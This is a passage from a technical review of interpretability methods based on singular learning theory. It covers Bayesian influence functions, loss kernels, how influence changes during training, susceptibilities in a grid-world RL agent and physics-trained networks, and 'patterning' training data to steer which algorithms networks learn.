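| BIF | −Cov[ℓ_i, ℓ_j] | Built from the loss on the training sample |
| Loss kernel | Cov[ℓ_i, ℓ_j] | Built from the loss on the training sample |
| Influence matrix | −Cov[ℓ_i − L, ℓ_j − L] | Built from the population loss |

Elliott and Murfet call the loss kernel the population version of the BIF, but Adam and colleagues define the kernel with the training loss and leave a population version to future work.

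Centring, the subtraction of L, makes more difference. The earlier example of a single weight with loss L = w², nβ = 30 and no pull shows this when the data consist of two equally common examples with losses 1.5w² and 0.5w². Since w² has a variance of 1/1800, the BIF is −0.75/1800 ≈ −0.00042, so extra weight on either example lowers the loss on the other. The entry in the influence matrix is nevertheless positive, at +0.25/1800 ≈ +0.00014, because extra weight on the first example lowers the loss on the second by less than it lowers the average loss. A positive BIF therefore indicates actual harm, whereas a positive entry in the influence matrix, like a positive per-token susceptibility, may only indicate below-average help.

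### Comparison with Hessian-based methods

The classical influence function requires inverting the Hessian, which has about four trillion entries for a network with two million weights. Practical methods approximate the Hessian and add a constant, called damping, to the curvature so that the inverse exists. EK-FAC, one of the best of these methods, ignores interactions between layers and replaces each layer's block of the Hessian with a product of two much smaller matrices.

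The constant γ acts as damping in the BIF. When the loss is nearly quadratic, the local BIF and the damped influence function agree at leading order. When γ is very large, the weights vary almost equally in all directions, so the covariance becomes proportional to the dot product of the two examples' gradients. This dot product is a simple attribution method called GradSim, which ignores curvature and needs no sampling.

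Kreer and colleagues tested how well these methods predict the results of retraining. They retrained ResNet-9, an image classifier with about two million weights, on 100 random subsets of the training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each subset, they added up the influence scores of its images to predict the losses on 10,000 test images, then computed the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses. The average correlation is called the linear datamodelling score.

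The BIF scored about as well as EK-FAC, doing slightly better when the subsets came from a small pool of images and slightly worse when the pool was large. Both methods beat GradSim and TRAK, which compresses the gradients with random projections before correcting for curvature. EK-FAC was about five times faster than the BIF.

When Kreer and colleagues repeated the whole experiment with new random seeds, the scores varied considerably, though those of the different methods rose and fell together. They conclude that either the score is unreliable or influence functions in general miss the real effect of individual examples. The published formula is another reason to doubt the score, because it ranks the test images within each retrained network. If the code does the same, a method could score well partly by telling hard images from easy ones, which doesn't require predicting the effect of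 the choice of training data.

The BIF did worse in a language model. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M on 100 random halves of a set of 4,096 Wikipedia passages and predicted the losses on 256 others:

| Method | Linear datamodelling score |
|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 |
| GradSim | 0.198 |
| BIF | 0.110 |

Even with the best sampler settings from a wide search, the BIF scored only about half as high as GradSim, which ignores curvature. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of sampling. That is plausible, since an exactly computed BIF would approach GradSim as the pull grew stronger. However, the walks varied only the attention weights, so the two methods did not cover the same parts of the network. The result is also a reason for caution about susceptibilities, because *Towards Spectroscopy* found its 510 clusters in the same model with the same kind of sampling, though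 with very different settings.

On the largest models tested, which had up to 2.8 billion weights, the BIF was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC for 400 training texts and 18 queries. EK-FAC first has to fit its approximation of the Hessian, for which Kreer and colleagues used a million texts. The fitted matrices for the 2.8-billion-weight model occupied 41 GiB. EK-FAC needs this fit only once, so the BIF's advantage shrinks as the number of queries grows. Retraining such large models would have taken too much computation, so the BIF's accuracy is untested on the models where it was faster. It was slower than EK-FAC on the network where it matched EK-FAC's accuracy.

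The BIF can also measure correlations between individual tokens, which would be impractical with EK-FAC. In Pythia-2.8B, some of the strongest correlations were between "She" and the French "elle", "3" and "three", and "objectives" and "goals". The tokens in each pair are different, so repetition can't explain these correlations.

### Maps of examples from the loss kernel

Adam and colleagues prove that the loss kernel is zero between examples from two tasks if the network uses separate weights for each task. Suppose the losses on task A depend only on one group of weights and the losses on task B only on the rest. The total loss is then a function of the first group plus a function of the second, and the pull towards w* splits in the same way. The local posterior is therefore a product of two distributions, so the two groups of weights vary independently, and the loss on any A example has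 zero covariance with the loss on any B example.

The researchers looked for this pattern in a two-layer transformer trained to add and divide whole numbers modulo 97, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 97. Each operation had its own set of tokens. They computed the kernel for 5,000 addition problems and 5,000 division problems. Covariances were close to zero between the two tasks and much larger within each task. A UMAP plot showed one cluster for addition and one for division, plus a small cluster for divisions of zero, which always give zero.

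This is an easy test because addition and division use separate tokens. The embedding weights for one task's tokens have no effect on the other task's problems, so part of the separation was built into the network. The attention layers could have used the same mechanism for both tasks. Varying only the weights that both tasks can use would better test whether the network had learned separate mechanisms. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know how the network computes its answers.

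They also applied the kernel to Inception-v1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes belong to a hierarchy of categories called WordNet. For each of 10,000 images, they found the 30 most strongly correlated neighbours, leaving out images with the same label. The neighbours shared a WordNet category more often than expected by chance, especially at intermediate levels such as types of animal. The map separated animals from objects, with fruit and vegetables in between, and contained regions for dogs, birds, insects and musical instruments.

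The researchers had to exclude links between images with the same label, because random changes to the final layer raise or lower the score of a whole class, so the losses on all its images move together. With ten steps of SGLD, they could recover the labels perfectly even from an untrained network. Once they removed the same-label links, the untrained network's map had almost no structure. The categories appeared gradually during training, with animals and objects separating by step 710 and dogs forming a cluster by step 1,388. The comparison with an untrained network, a control that the study of token clusters in Pythia-14M lacks, is good evidence that the categories come from training.

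The map also depends on γ. Neighbouring images tended to have similar colours when the pull was weak (γ = 100) and to belong to related categories when it was stronger (γ = 1,300). Adam and colleagues found that the kernel changed little once γ was high enough, which is reassuring. But a strong pull also brings the kernel closer to GradSim, so it would be useful to know whether plain gradients give the same map.

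The diagonal of the kernel contains the variance of each example's own loss. In singular learning theory, the sum of these variances over the training set estimates a quantity that determines the gap between training error and error on new data. Adam and colleagues gave 1,000 training images random wrong labels and trained the network until it converged. The average variance was 2.14 for the mislabelled images and 1.11 for the others. A randomly chosen mislabelled image had a higher variance than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one about 96% of the time. The network has to memorise a wrong label, and small changes to the weights easily disrupt what it has memorised.

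### How influence changes during training

Kreer and colleagues noticed that the BIF and EK-FAC sometimes give an influence opposite signs. When the network has to recognise a lemon, training images of oranges help according to the BIF but hurt according to EK-FAC. They suggest that both could be right at different levels of detail, because oranges help the network recognise fruit but not distinguish lemons from oranges.

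One example's influence on another can also reverse during training. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, trained a two-layer linear network to list the features of eight living things, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. Such a network first learns to distinguish animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats. The dog example improved the network's predictions for the sparrow while the network was learning about animals in general, but worsened them while it was learning to separate mammals from birds.

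A simplified calculation explains the reversal. Suppose the network still makes one shared prediction for dogs and sparrows, and the features are "moves", "has fur" and "has wings". The correct answers are (1, 1, 0) for the dog and (1, 0, 1) for the sparrow. Moving the prediction slightly towards one answer reduces the squared error on the other if the remaining errors on the two animals point in similar directions, meaning their dot product is positive.

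- At the start, the prediction is (0, 0, 0). The remaining errors are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), with a dot product of 1, so training on the dog helps with the sparrow.
- Later, the prediction is the average, (1, ½, ½). The remaining errors are (0, ½, −½) and (0, −½, ½), with a dot product of −½, so training on the dog does harm.

Once the network can tell the two apart, it no longer has to make a shared prediction, and the harm fades.

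Lee and colleagues checked the BIF against retraining without the dog, and the curves had similar shapes. They chose the sampler settings that best matched the retraining results, so the close fit is partly due to that choice. In a more convincing second experiment, they removed the dog for only 100 passes through the data, at different times. Removing it around pass 3,000 hurt learning about the cat the most, and removing it around pass 6,000 helped the most. The BIF had its largest helpful and harmful values at about the same times. Methods that add up an example's influence over all of training could miss both effects because the effects partly cancel.

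Lee and colleagues had predicted such peaks from the theory of phase transitions. If the posterior is divided between two kinds of solution, with shares π and 1 − π, the covariance of two losses gains an extra term:

π(1 − π) × (difference in average ℓ_i) × (difference in average ℓ_j)

If moving from one solution to the other lowers the two losses by 0.4 and 0.2, the term is 0.02 when the shares are equal and about 0.007 when they are 90% and 10%. The term is largest midway through the transition and for the examples whose losses differ most between the two solutions.

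The toy experiment confirms the peaks but not this explanation for them. The pull towards the trained weights is meant to keep the local posterior near a single solution, so the posterior may not contain both solutions. The researchers also derived similar curves from the equations of gradient descent for this network, without assuming that the posterior splits. They say the main gap in their theory is the link between Bayesian learning and ordinary training.

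One study of Pythia-14M measured average influence between classes of tokens, such as parts of words, brackets and tokens that complete a repeated sequence. Influence among the repeated-sequence tokens began to grow at around step 128, peaked at about step 30,000 and then declined. An earlier study had found similar timing for the induction circuit. On average, opening and closing brackets helped each other at first and later harmed each other, but opening and closing square brackets came to help each other, as did curly and angle brackets.

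In a more controlled test, Lee and colleagues used another Pythia-14M, which they trained themselves and saved every 100 steps. They made sequences of random tokens in which the second half repeated the first. As the induction heads formed, the losses on the repeated halves of different sequences became strongly correlated, while the losses on the first halves did not. Because no two sequences shared a token, the correlation can't come from the tokens themselves. This is the clearest evidence in these three studies that examples can be linked because the network handles them with the same mechanism.

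Lee and colleagues tested whether influence indicates when data matter most. They trained a 3-million-parameter transformer several times from the same starting point, each time giving induction tokens four times their usual weight during a different 500-step window. Without extra weight, induction heads formed at about step 7,000. Extra weight starting at step 4,000 or 5,000 made them form as early as step 5,000. In the earliest windows, extra weight delayed the heads or prevented stable ones from forming. As the researchers had predicted, the influence among induction tokens in the unmodified network was rapidly becoming more helpful during the later windows.

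The result shows that the same data can speed up or disrupt the growth of a circuit, depending on when the network is trained on it. It is weaker evidence that the BIF is the best guide to timing, because the later windows were also closer to when the heads would have formed anyway. The runs shared one starting point, so other networks might have sensitive periods at different times.

### From groups of examples to groups of weights

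A table of examples can reveal a mechanism spread over several heads, which the response matrix can miss because no single head stands out. Disturbing a mechanism for brackets, for instance, changes the losses on many bracket examples together, so they can form a group even if the mechanism spans several heads.

But the table can't show where in the network the mechanism is. Suppose u and v are weights, and two equally common examples have losses (u + v)² and (u − v)². The total loss is proportional to u² + v², so u and v vary independently and by the same amount. The sum u + v is then independent of the difference u − v, and the covariance of the two losses is zero. The examples therefore fall into separate groups, even though each loss depends on both weights. If u belongs to one head and v to another, neither head is specialised for either example.

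In any network, the pull towards w* is equally strong in all directions, so rotating the space of weights around w* leaves every covariance unchanged. A rotation can spread a mechanism from one head across all of them without changing the exact loss kernel. At best, separate groups of examples suggest that the network's mechanisms use separate directions in weight space. Adam and colleagues likewise note that mechanisms may separate only after a change of coordinates.

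Even this weaker conclusion can be wrong. If a single weight w varies symmetrically around zero, the losses 1 + w and w² have zero covariance, although both depend on w. Two examples can also be strongly correlated without sharing a specialised mechanism, as the images with identical labels are in the untrained network.

Researchers could connect groups of examples with parts of a network by computing a separate loss kernel for each head, varying only that head's weights. If bracket examples were strongly correlated in the kernels for one group of heads and nearly uncorrelated in the kernels for all other heads, that would link the bracket examples to the first group. Disabling the heads in that group would then test whether the network needs them for brackets.

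## Reinforcement learning agents and networks trained on physical data

All the networks discussed so far learned from fixed datasets. A reinforcement learning agent learns from rewards for its actions, and its actions determine what it encounters next, so there is no fixed dataset to shift. In *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to an agent whose behaviour they already understood, so they could compare the measurements with known changes during training.

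### Replacing the loss with regret

The agent is a mouse on an 11 × 11 grid. It moves up, down, left or right until it reaches a piece of cheese or runs out of time. Reaching the cheese in one step earns a reward of 1, and each extra step reduces the reward by 2%. The cheese is in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and can be anywhere in the rest. The network receives a picture of the grid and has about 197,000 weights in six components: three convolutional blocks that process the picture, two fully connected layers, and a policy layer that scores the four moves.

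The regret G(w) takes the place of the loss. It is the best possible average reward minus the agent's average reward, and the local posterior becomes

p(w) ∝ exp{ −nβ G(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w*‖² }

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) justify this choice in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* with a principle from control theory that treats probability as falling exponentially with cost. They also prove that the LLC has the same role here as in ordinary Bayesian learning, provided that the best agents earn the best possible reward in every episode and not just on average. This condition holds on the grid, where each move has only one possible result, but not in most environments that involve chance. The covariance formula holds whether or not the condition is met.

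Instead of shifting a dataset, the researchers shift the distribution of starting positions. A start state s is one placement of the mouse and the cheese, and there are 14,520 of them. Moving a fraction h of the episodes to s changes the regret to (1 − h)G + hG_s, where G_s is the regret from s. This has the same form as a mixture of two datasets, so the same derivation gives

χ = −Cov[φ, G_s − G]

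The observable φ is the rise in regret when only one component's weights vary. The response matrix therefore has a row for each start state and a column for each of the six components.

On such a small grid, the researchers could calculate the regret exactly, so the random walks were the only source of error. In a larger environment, they would have to estimate the regret by running the agent many times at each draw, which takes far more computation than calculating the loss on text. Reward models avoid this problem because they learn from a fixed set of preferences, as in *Patterning in Practice*.

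### Three phases of training

Elliott and colleagues had already found that the agent's behaviour develops in three phases. The susceptibilities changed in size along with it:

| Stage of training | What the agent does | Standard deviation of susceptibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 0.0004 |
| Phase 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, through the cheese if possible | 0.003 |
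| Start of phase 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 0.012 |
| End of phase 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 0.002 |

In phase 1 the convolutional blocks accounted for 1.2% of the variance in the susceptibilities, but from phase 2 onward they accounted for most of it. This matches the known behaviour of the agent, which ignores the picture in phase 1 and needs it afterwards. The refined LLCs of the components show the same change. This shift is the study's clearest result about parts of the network, although anyone who knew the agent's behaviour could have predicted it.

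Even in phase 1, start states with the mouse to the right of the cheese, below it, or both had larger susceptibilities than most others. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as a latent geometric "understanding" of the environment. A simpler explanation is that these are the only states from which an agent moving up and left is likely to reach the cheese. For the other states, small changes to the weights hardly affect the regret, so G_s is nearly constant and the susceptibilities are nearly equal whatever the network has learned.

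Two other small sets of states also stood out for their larger susceptibilities. In one, the mouse starts on the top row and the cheese is just below the top-left corner. In the other, the mouse starts somewhere along the left edge and the cheese is in the top row, next to the same corner. The susceptibilities are probably larger because the mouse soon arrives in the corner and then needs only one unlikely step to reach the cheese. These states make up only about 20 of the 14,520, but they matter for later learning. When the researchers removed them from training, only 67% of runs reached phase 3, compared with 91% of unmodified runs. When they instead removed the mirror-image states near the opposite corner, 89% of runs reached it.

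At the start of phase 3, the agent goes straight to the cheese from everywhere, but the start states form two groups with different susceptibilities. Susceptibilities are low when the mouse is to the right of the cheese, below it, or both, and mostly large and positive otherwise. The phase 2 agent already handled the first group well, since its route to the corner could pass through the cheese. The researchers suggest that the network kept a simple routine for the first group and added a more complex one for the second. The groups then gradually merge and the LLC falls, while the behaviour hardly changes.

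Groups also appeared in networks trained with the cheese equally likely to be anywhere. In 79% of 101 such networks, one or two of the four straight directions had distinctly low susceptibilities, and these directions varied between networks. The initial weights largely determined which directions stood out. The average distance between two runs' patterns, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, was 0.024 when the runs had the same initial weights and 0.971 when they had different ones. The close agreement between runs with the same initial weights makes sampling noise an unlikely explanation for the patterns, and partly answers Truong's objection that the framework doesn't address reproducibility.

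### Steering the mouse

To test whether the groups reflect real differences in computation, Elliott and colleagues used activation steering, which changes a network's activations as it runs. Suppose the cheese is three cells to the left of the mouse. The researchers recorded the activations a of one layer, moved the cheese to three cells to the right of the mouse, and recorded the new activations a′. They then replaced a with

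a + s(a′ − a)

and found the smallest s at which the mouse no longer preferred to move left. At s = 1, the later layers receive exactly what they would receive if the cheese were on the right, so the change normally occurs between 0 and 1. The researchers expected a specialised routine to be harder to disrupt, which would mean a higher threshold for the directions with low susceptibilities.

In 79 of the networks trained with the cheese placed uniformly, the threshold at the second fully connected layer averaged 0.076 higher for those directions, and it was higher in 76% of the networks. The difference was present from the third convolutional block onward, absent in the second and slightly reversed in the first. Steering doesn't use the local posterior, so this is good evidence that the susceptibilities reflect a real asymmetry.

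It is weaker evidence for two routines, because the thresholds for opposite directions are linked. If the preferred move changes from left to right at s = 0.55, running the same test from a′ back to a gives a threshold of 0.45. A network with a single routine and a slight bias towards moving left would also produce a difference.

A second check is not fully independent of the susceptibility estimates. The researchers measured the average regret for each direction while all the weights varied, and it correlated strongly with the susceptibilities early in phase 3 (0.77 for uniform training and 0.87 for the original mixture). But the susceptibility estimate for every component already includes the average regret from the relevant start state during the full random walk. This alone will tend to give directions with higher average regret higher susceptibilities.

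Several results also count against the idea that the network inherited a simple routine from phase 2:

- In another set of 104 networks, 25 skipped phase 2. Steering showed a larger difference between directions in those networks than in the ones that had passed through it, which is the opposite of what an inherited routine would predict.
- In the same set, the mouse was harder to steer when it was directly to the right of the cheese or directly below it, even in networks whose susceptibilities did not single out those directions.
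- In the uniformly trained networks, the low-susceptibility directions had almost disappeared by the end of training, when only 2 of 97 networks still had them by the same criterion. The directions that had stood out earlier were still harder to steer, and the average difference had grown to 0.127.

The fact that the groups merged therefore doesn't show that the asymmetry had disappeared. The researchers acknowledge this tension and conclude that susceptibilities capture only part of the asymmetry.

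Changing the training data was a more successful way to influence which start states form a separate group. When 30% of episodes started with the mouse directly to the right of the cheese, only the start states in that direction formed a separate group in 77 of 100 networks, compared with about 15% of networks under uniform training.

But these groups consist of start states (the rows of the response matrix), not network components. At the start of phase 3, the first principal component typically explained about 95% of the variance, mostly through the convolutional blocks. The matrix gives no sign that different network components handle different groups. Two routines could share the same convolutional blocks, and dividing the network into only six large components could not separate them.

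The groups also depend on the distribution that defines the local posterior. In networks trained with the cheese often in the corner, the groups did not appear consistently when the researchers based the posterior on uniform starts, even in phase 3, when the weights are close to optimal for both distributions. Earlier in training, the weights may not be near a minimum of the regret for uniform starts, and the researchers consider estimates made away from a minimum questionable.

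### Grids with a connected path

*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* deliberately measures responses away from the training distribution. Its first experiment is about percolation, the formation of a connected path through randomly occupied sites. Each site of a 16 × 16 grid is occupied with probability h, and the dataset includes only grids with a path from bottom to top. A transformer with about 15 million weights receives h and predicts the sites one at a time, starting at the bottom. It is trained on a mix of grids with h from 0.35 to 0.6.

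Here h is a physical property of the grids and not the fraction of new data. For each h, the study builds a local posterior from the loss on grids with that value alone and estimates how it responds to a further small change in h. The observable is the loss on the same grids, with all the network's weights free to vary. If k is the number of occupied sites in a grid x and ℓ is the network's loss on that grid, then

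χ(h) = −Cov_w[ φ, Cov_x(k, ℓ) ] / ( h(1 − h) )

The inner covariance is over grids and the outer one is over weights. The formula follows because raising h makes fuller grids more probable, at a relative rate of (k − average k) / (h(1 − h)). At h = 0.5, for example, raising h by 0.001 makes a grid with ten more occupied sites than average about 4% more probable.

During training, χ(h) was negative for h below about 0.475, the middle of the training range, and positive above it. It shrank towards zero everywhere as training went on. The researchers conclude that the network first fitted typical grids best and later became calibrated across the whole range. This inference is indirect, because the formula keeps the test grids fixed while the posterior shifts, whereas comparing how well the network fits different values of h also requires changing the test grids. The researchers note that the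 pattern reflects the training mixture and nothing specific to percolation.

To isolate what the network had learned about paths, the researchers counted only the loss at critical sites. A site is critical if leaving it empty would make a path to the top impossible, given the sites already visible to the network. This part of the response was positive at every h and largest when h was small. The researchers took this to mean that sparse grids make connected paths easier to learn, and the retraining experiment described earlier supported this. In that experiment, they measured success by giving each network half a grid to complete and recording the height of the tallest connected cluster.

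Simpler quantities were worse guides than susceptibilities. The loss did not change steadily with h, and the size of its gradient was noisy. The dot product between the gradient for grids at a given h and the gradient for critical sites ranked the values of h consistently, but it changed sign twice while the network was learning about paths. The dot product needs no sampling, so the advantage of susceptibilities is modest. Sparse grids probably contain more critical sites, since a thin path leaves fewer alternatives. If so, counting those sites might have led to the same choice of training data without measuring the network.

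The responses showed nothing unusual near h ≈ 0.593, where paths suddenly become possible on an infinite grid. The researchers attribute this to the small size of their grids and did not design the experiment to study the transition. The experiment separates kinds of site in the data, but it can't show which parts of the network handle paths because the random walks vary the whole network.

### Colliding particles

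The second experiment does restrict the measurement to part of a network. A transformer with about 433,000 weights predicts how 64 round particles in a box will move over a short interval as they fall and collide. Each particle has its own residual stream, and only the attention heads carry information between particles.

This system has no parameter like h, so the researchers introduce one. They choose a quantity ψ(x), here the total collision force in state x, and define

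q_h(x) ∝ q(x) exp{hψ(x)}

If half the states had ψ = 0 and half had ψ = 1, setting h = 0.1 would change their shares to 47.5% and 52.5%. The susceptibility at h = 0 is then

χ = −Cov_w[ φ, Cov_x(ψ, ℓ) ]

In the two-state example, the inner covariance is a quarter of the difference between the losses on the two kinds of state.

Earlier applications instead mixed two text datasets or gave more weight to a single example. A function such as ψ is useful when a separate dataset of collisions would be hard to assemble. But it adds no information beyond the susceptibilities for single examples, because χ equals the covariance, across the data, between ψ and those susceptibilities. This follows from exchanging the order of the two covariances.

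The observable was the loss when only the attention heads varied. Its susceptibility was positive early in training, meaning more collisions would have raised the average loss. It then quickly became negative, just as the network's error on colliding particles fell sharply. When all the weights varied, the susceptibility stayed flat and did not show this change.

Independent evidence also shows that attention heads can acquire this role. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2025) had already reported, in *Emergence of Computational Structure in a Neural Network Physics Simulator*, that structures in the attention heads of a similar network learn to detect collisions. Attention heads must play some such role in this architecture, since particles can't exchange information any other way. The new measurement mainly adds when the ability appears, which the error on colliding particles already shows.

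It also treats all 32 heads as one component, so it can't show whether a few heads specialise in collisions or all of them contribute. Running a separate random walk for each head could tell these apart. If the susceptibility of only some heads changed sign when the error fell, disabling those heads should harm predictions for colliding particles much more than for other particles.

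## Choosing training data to change internal structure

The percolation study used one measured response to choose grids that made connected paths easier to learn. *Patterning* (George Wang and Daniel Murfet, ICML 2026) turned this idea into a general method. Researchers first decide how the posterior averages of some observables should change. They then use the response matrix to calculate which training data to give more or less weight, and retrain the network on the reweighted data. Retraining also tests the measurements, because the network would not change in the intended way if the responses had nothing to do with learning.

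### Inverting the response matrix

Let μ be the list of posterior averages of the chosen observables, such as the component losses of several heads. Let dq be a list of small changes in the share of each kind of data, and let A be the response matrix turned on its side, with a row for each observable and a column for each kind of data. A susceptibility is a rate of change divided by nβ, so the averages change by

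dμ = nβ A dq

Apart from the factor nβ, A is therefore the derivative of the map from data to posterior averages. Patterning solves the equation for the data:

dq = (1/nβ) A⁺ dμ

A⁺ is the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse, which exists even for matrices that have no ordinary inverse. With 16 heads and thousands of tokens, many data changes have the same predicted effect, and this formula gives the one with the smallest sum of squares. If no data change can produce the wanted dμ, the formula gives the one that comes closest.

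The singular value decomposition of A is a sum of terms σ_k u_k v_kᵀ, where v_k is a pattern across the data, u_k is a pattern across the observables and σ_k is the strength of the link between them. Changing the data by one unit along v_k moves the averages by nβσ_k along u_k. The pseudo-inverse reverses this by dividing by σ_k, so when σ_k is small, moving the averages along u_k requires a large change in the data.

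Suppose there are two heads and two data patterns, with nβ = 1 and these responses:

| | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Head 2 | 0.95 | 1.05 |

The heads respond almost alike. The singular value is 2 for changes that shift both patterns' weights equally, and 0.1 for changes that raise one weight and lower the other by the same amount. Raising both averages by 0.1 takes 0.05 more weight on each pattern. Raising the first average by 0.1 and lowering the second by 0.1 requires raising the weight on pattern 1 by 1 and lowering the weight on pattern 2 by 1, so each weight has to change 20 times as much.

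Small singular values also magnify estimation errors. If the sampler estimated 1.05 as 0.975 and 0.95 as 1.025, each entry would be wrong by only 0.075, but the formula would then give −2 on pattern 1 and +2 on pattern 2. With the true responses, this would lower the first average by 0.2 and raise the second by 0.2, twice as much as intended and in the wrong direction. The errors would not affect the formula's result for raising both averages together.

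Elliott and Murfet calculate that an error of size δ in the matrix causes an error of about δ/σ² in the pseudo-inverse. They recommend ridge regularisation, which replaces the factor 1/σ with σ/(σ² + κ) for a small constant κ. With κ = 0.01, the factor for the singular value of 2 hardly changes, while the factor for 0.1 falls from 10 to 5. If the estimates are right, the researcher then gets only half of the wanted difference between the heads, but with the wrong estimates above, the unwanted change shrinks from 0.2 to 0.04. Elliott and Murfet also prove that the ridge pseudo-inverse calculated from estimates converges to that of the true matrix. The plain pseudo-inverse has no such guarantee, because it jumps when a singular value reaches zero.

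This problem is most serious for the contrasts that would reveal modules. In the small two-layer transformer, the first principal component accounts for 95.75% of the variance and the second for 2.24%, so the second singular value is about 15% of the first. Moving one group of heads relative to the others therefore takes a larger change in the data than moving all the heads together, and it relies on less certain estimates.

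### Speeding up and delaying the induction circuit

The first experiment in *Patterning* avoids the inversion, because when the wanted change is a single pattern u_k, the best data change is proportional to v_k. Baker and colleagues had linked the second principal component (PC2) to the induction circuit and to repeated sequences, so Wang and Murfet reweighted each training token by its PC2 score.

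Wang and Murfet measured the susceptibilities in the finished network, on about as much text as 4,000 training steps use. They gave tokens with a PC2 score below −2, which are mostly continuations of repeated sequences, a weight of a in the training loss. Tokens with a score above 0 kept their normal weight of 1, and between −2 and 0 the weight changed linearly with the score. With a = 4, for example, a token with a score of −1 had a weight of 2.5. They trained four new networks for each of four values of a. Training ran for up to about 20,000 steps and went through the same text several times.

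| Weight a | Induction heads | Share of variance on PC2 (one network) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none formed | 0.98% |
| 1 (normal training) | Usually one, sometimes two | 2.96% |
| 2 | Formed earlier | 2.88% |
| 4 | Formed earlier, often three | 2.16% |

Wang and Murfet identified the heads by their attention patterns, which do not depend on susceptibilities. The scores for induction heads and for previous-token heads changed in similar ways. With a = 0, the susceptibilities for repeated sequences were also about a tenth of their normal size.

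The effect is large and appears across several random seeds, so the tokens that PC2 selects clearly matter for the growth of the circuit. But those tokens are repetitions, and a network that isn't rewarded for predicting repeated tokens is unlikely to learn to copy, so the result with a = 0 is close to inevitable. The experiment mainly confirms that PC2 finds the right tokens.

A simple rule can find such tokens too. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes a training method called HAPAX, which ignores the loss on every token that a model could predict by copying what followed an earlier matching pair. In a run with the Pythia models' training settings, the rule excluded 13.2 billion of 41.7 billion tokens, or 31.7%. Lee and colleagues also selected induction tokens without PC2 when they changed the timing of the circuit. Selecting tokens by PC2 took about 7.7 billion forward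 passes, roughly 500 times the computation used to train the small network. It might work for a pattern that nobody has described yet, but that advantage doesn't apply to induction, which is the best-described pattern.

The experiment also tests the heads less strongly than the tokens. The PC2 scores came from an analysis of all 16 heads together, in which PC2 mainly separates the two layers. Taken literally, the formula predicts that one layer's component losses will shift relative to the other's in the posterior around the finished weights. Wang and Murfet instead measured whether new networks developed induction heads. They had good reason, from what they knew about the circuit, to expect an effect on this development, but the formula doesn't predict it.

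Setting a = 0 also changed the heads' responses to parts of words, word endings, numbers and opening brackets. Every reweighting, including the ones that strengthened the circuit, gave a higher loss on the original text than normal training, so the changes that produced extra induction heads also made other predictions worse.

In two further experiments, Wang and Murfet changed the training text by hand instead of using susceptibilities to choose it. When they shortened every run of spaces to a single space, the spacing fin in the UMAP plot lost its orderly shape. They also replaced half of all closing curly brackets with runs of up to 50, and a new fin of brackets appeared. The first result is more convincing because they made the plot from the original text, so only the network had changed. They made the bracket plot from the altered text, whose long runs of brackets could account for some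 of the new fin. A plot of the original network on the same altered text would show how much of the fin comes from training.

### Selecting one of two algorithms

The second experiment in *Patterning* trains a small transformer to decide whether a sequence of up to 40 round brackets is correctly nested. The training data leave out sequences that have equally many opening and closing brackets in a wrong order, such as "))((", so a network can get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by just counting the brackets. Testing the network on the omitted sequences shows which algorithm it has learned. A network that checks nesting rejects them and scores close to 1, while one that counts accepts them and scores close to 0.

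Both algorithms reach the same training loss, so the Bayesian posterior favours the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet aimed to change the data so that the LLC would rise for one algorithm relative to the other. The response matrix has two rows here, χ^N for networks that check nesting and χ^E for networks that count. The observable in each row is the rise in loss when all the weights vary. If the two rows have equal length, the pseudo-inverse gives each example an extra weight proportional to

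χ^E − χ^N

to favour nesting, or to the opposite difference to favour counting.

Wang and Murfet started from 30 networks that another group had trained on the task. They measured the responses to 1,024 sequences and compared the three networks that scored highest on the omitted sequences with the three that scored lowest. The sequences with the largest differences suggested two types:

- "Almost nested" sequences are correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end. They should raise the LLC of the nesting algorithm.
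- "Almost equal" sequences have two brackets too many of one kind, and closing brackets outnumber opening ones for much of their length. They should raise the LLC of the counting algorithm.

The researchers then generated thousands of new sequences of each type and used them to replace some of the incorrect examples in the training set. They trained 100 networks on each version, using ten random seeds and ten orderings of the data.

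| Training data | Effect on the LLC in existing networks | Mean accuracy on omitted sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Original | | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" | Rose for nesting, hardly changed for counting | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" | Fell for both, and most for nesting | 0.497 |

When trained on more "almost nested" sequences, all 100 networks learned to count. Adding "almost equal" sequences shifted the balance towards nesting, but much less strongly. Because the two datasets had opposite effects, replacing many examples can't by itself explain the results. This is the paper's strongest evidence that susceptibilities can help researchers choose which mechanism a network learns, because the counting and nesting algorithms give the same answer on every added example.

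The LLC measurements fit the theory only half as well. The theory predicted that the "almost equal" sequences would make counting more complex, but they made nesting simpler instead. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for a first-order prediction. Another possible cause, which would remain even for tiny changes, is that the researchers calculated each new LLC with the loss on the new data, so its rate of change also contains a term that the susceptibility leaves out.

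Both results have a more ordinary explanation. A network that checks nesting must detect when closing brackets outnumber opening ones. In an "almost nested" sequence this happens only at the end, but the total count is clearly wrong. In an "almost equal" sequence the total is as close to balanced as a wrong total can be, but the order is wrong for much of the sequence. Each dataset is rich in examples that suit one algorithm, and somebody who knew both algorithms might have chosen the same examples by hand. Susceptibilities identified them without requiring that knowledge, although the researchers had to recognise the two types and write the rules for generating more.

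### Correcting a biased reward model

*Patterning in Practice*, published in September 2026 by Wang, Elizabeth Donoway and Murfet at Resolution, applies the method to a model of practical size. Developers use reward models to train chatbots, so a bias in the reward model can pass to the chatbot. Many reward models give higher scores to long answers and answers with lists and headings, whether or not they are correct. This bias comes partly from the preference data. In several open datasets, people chose the longer answer in 56% to 63% of the pairs.

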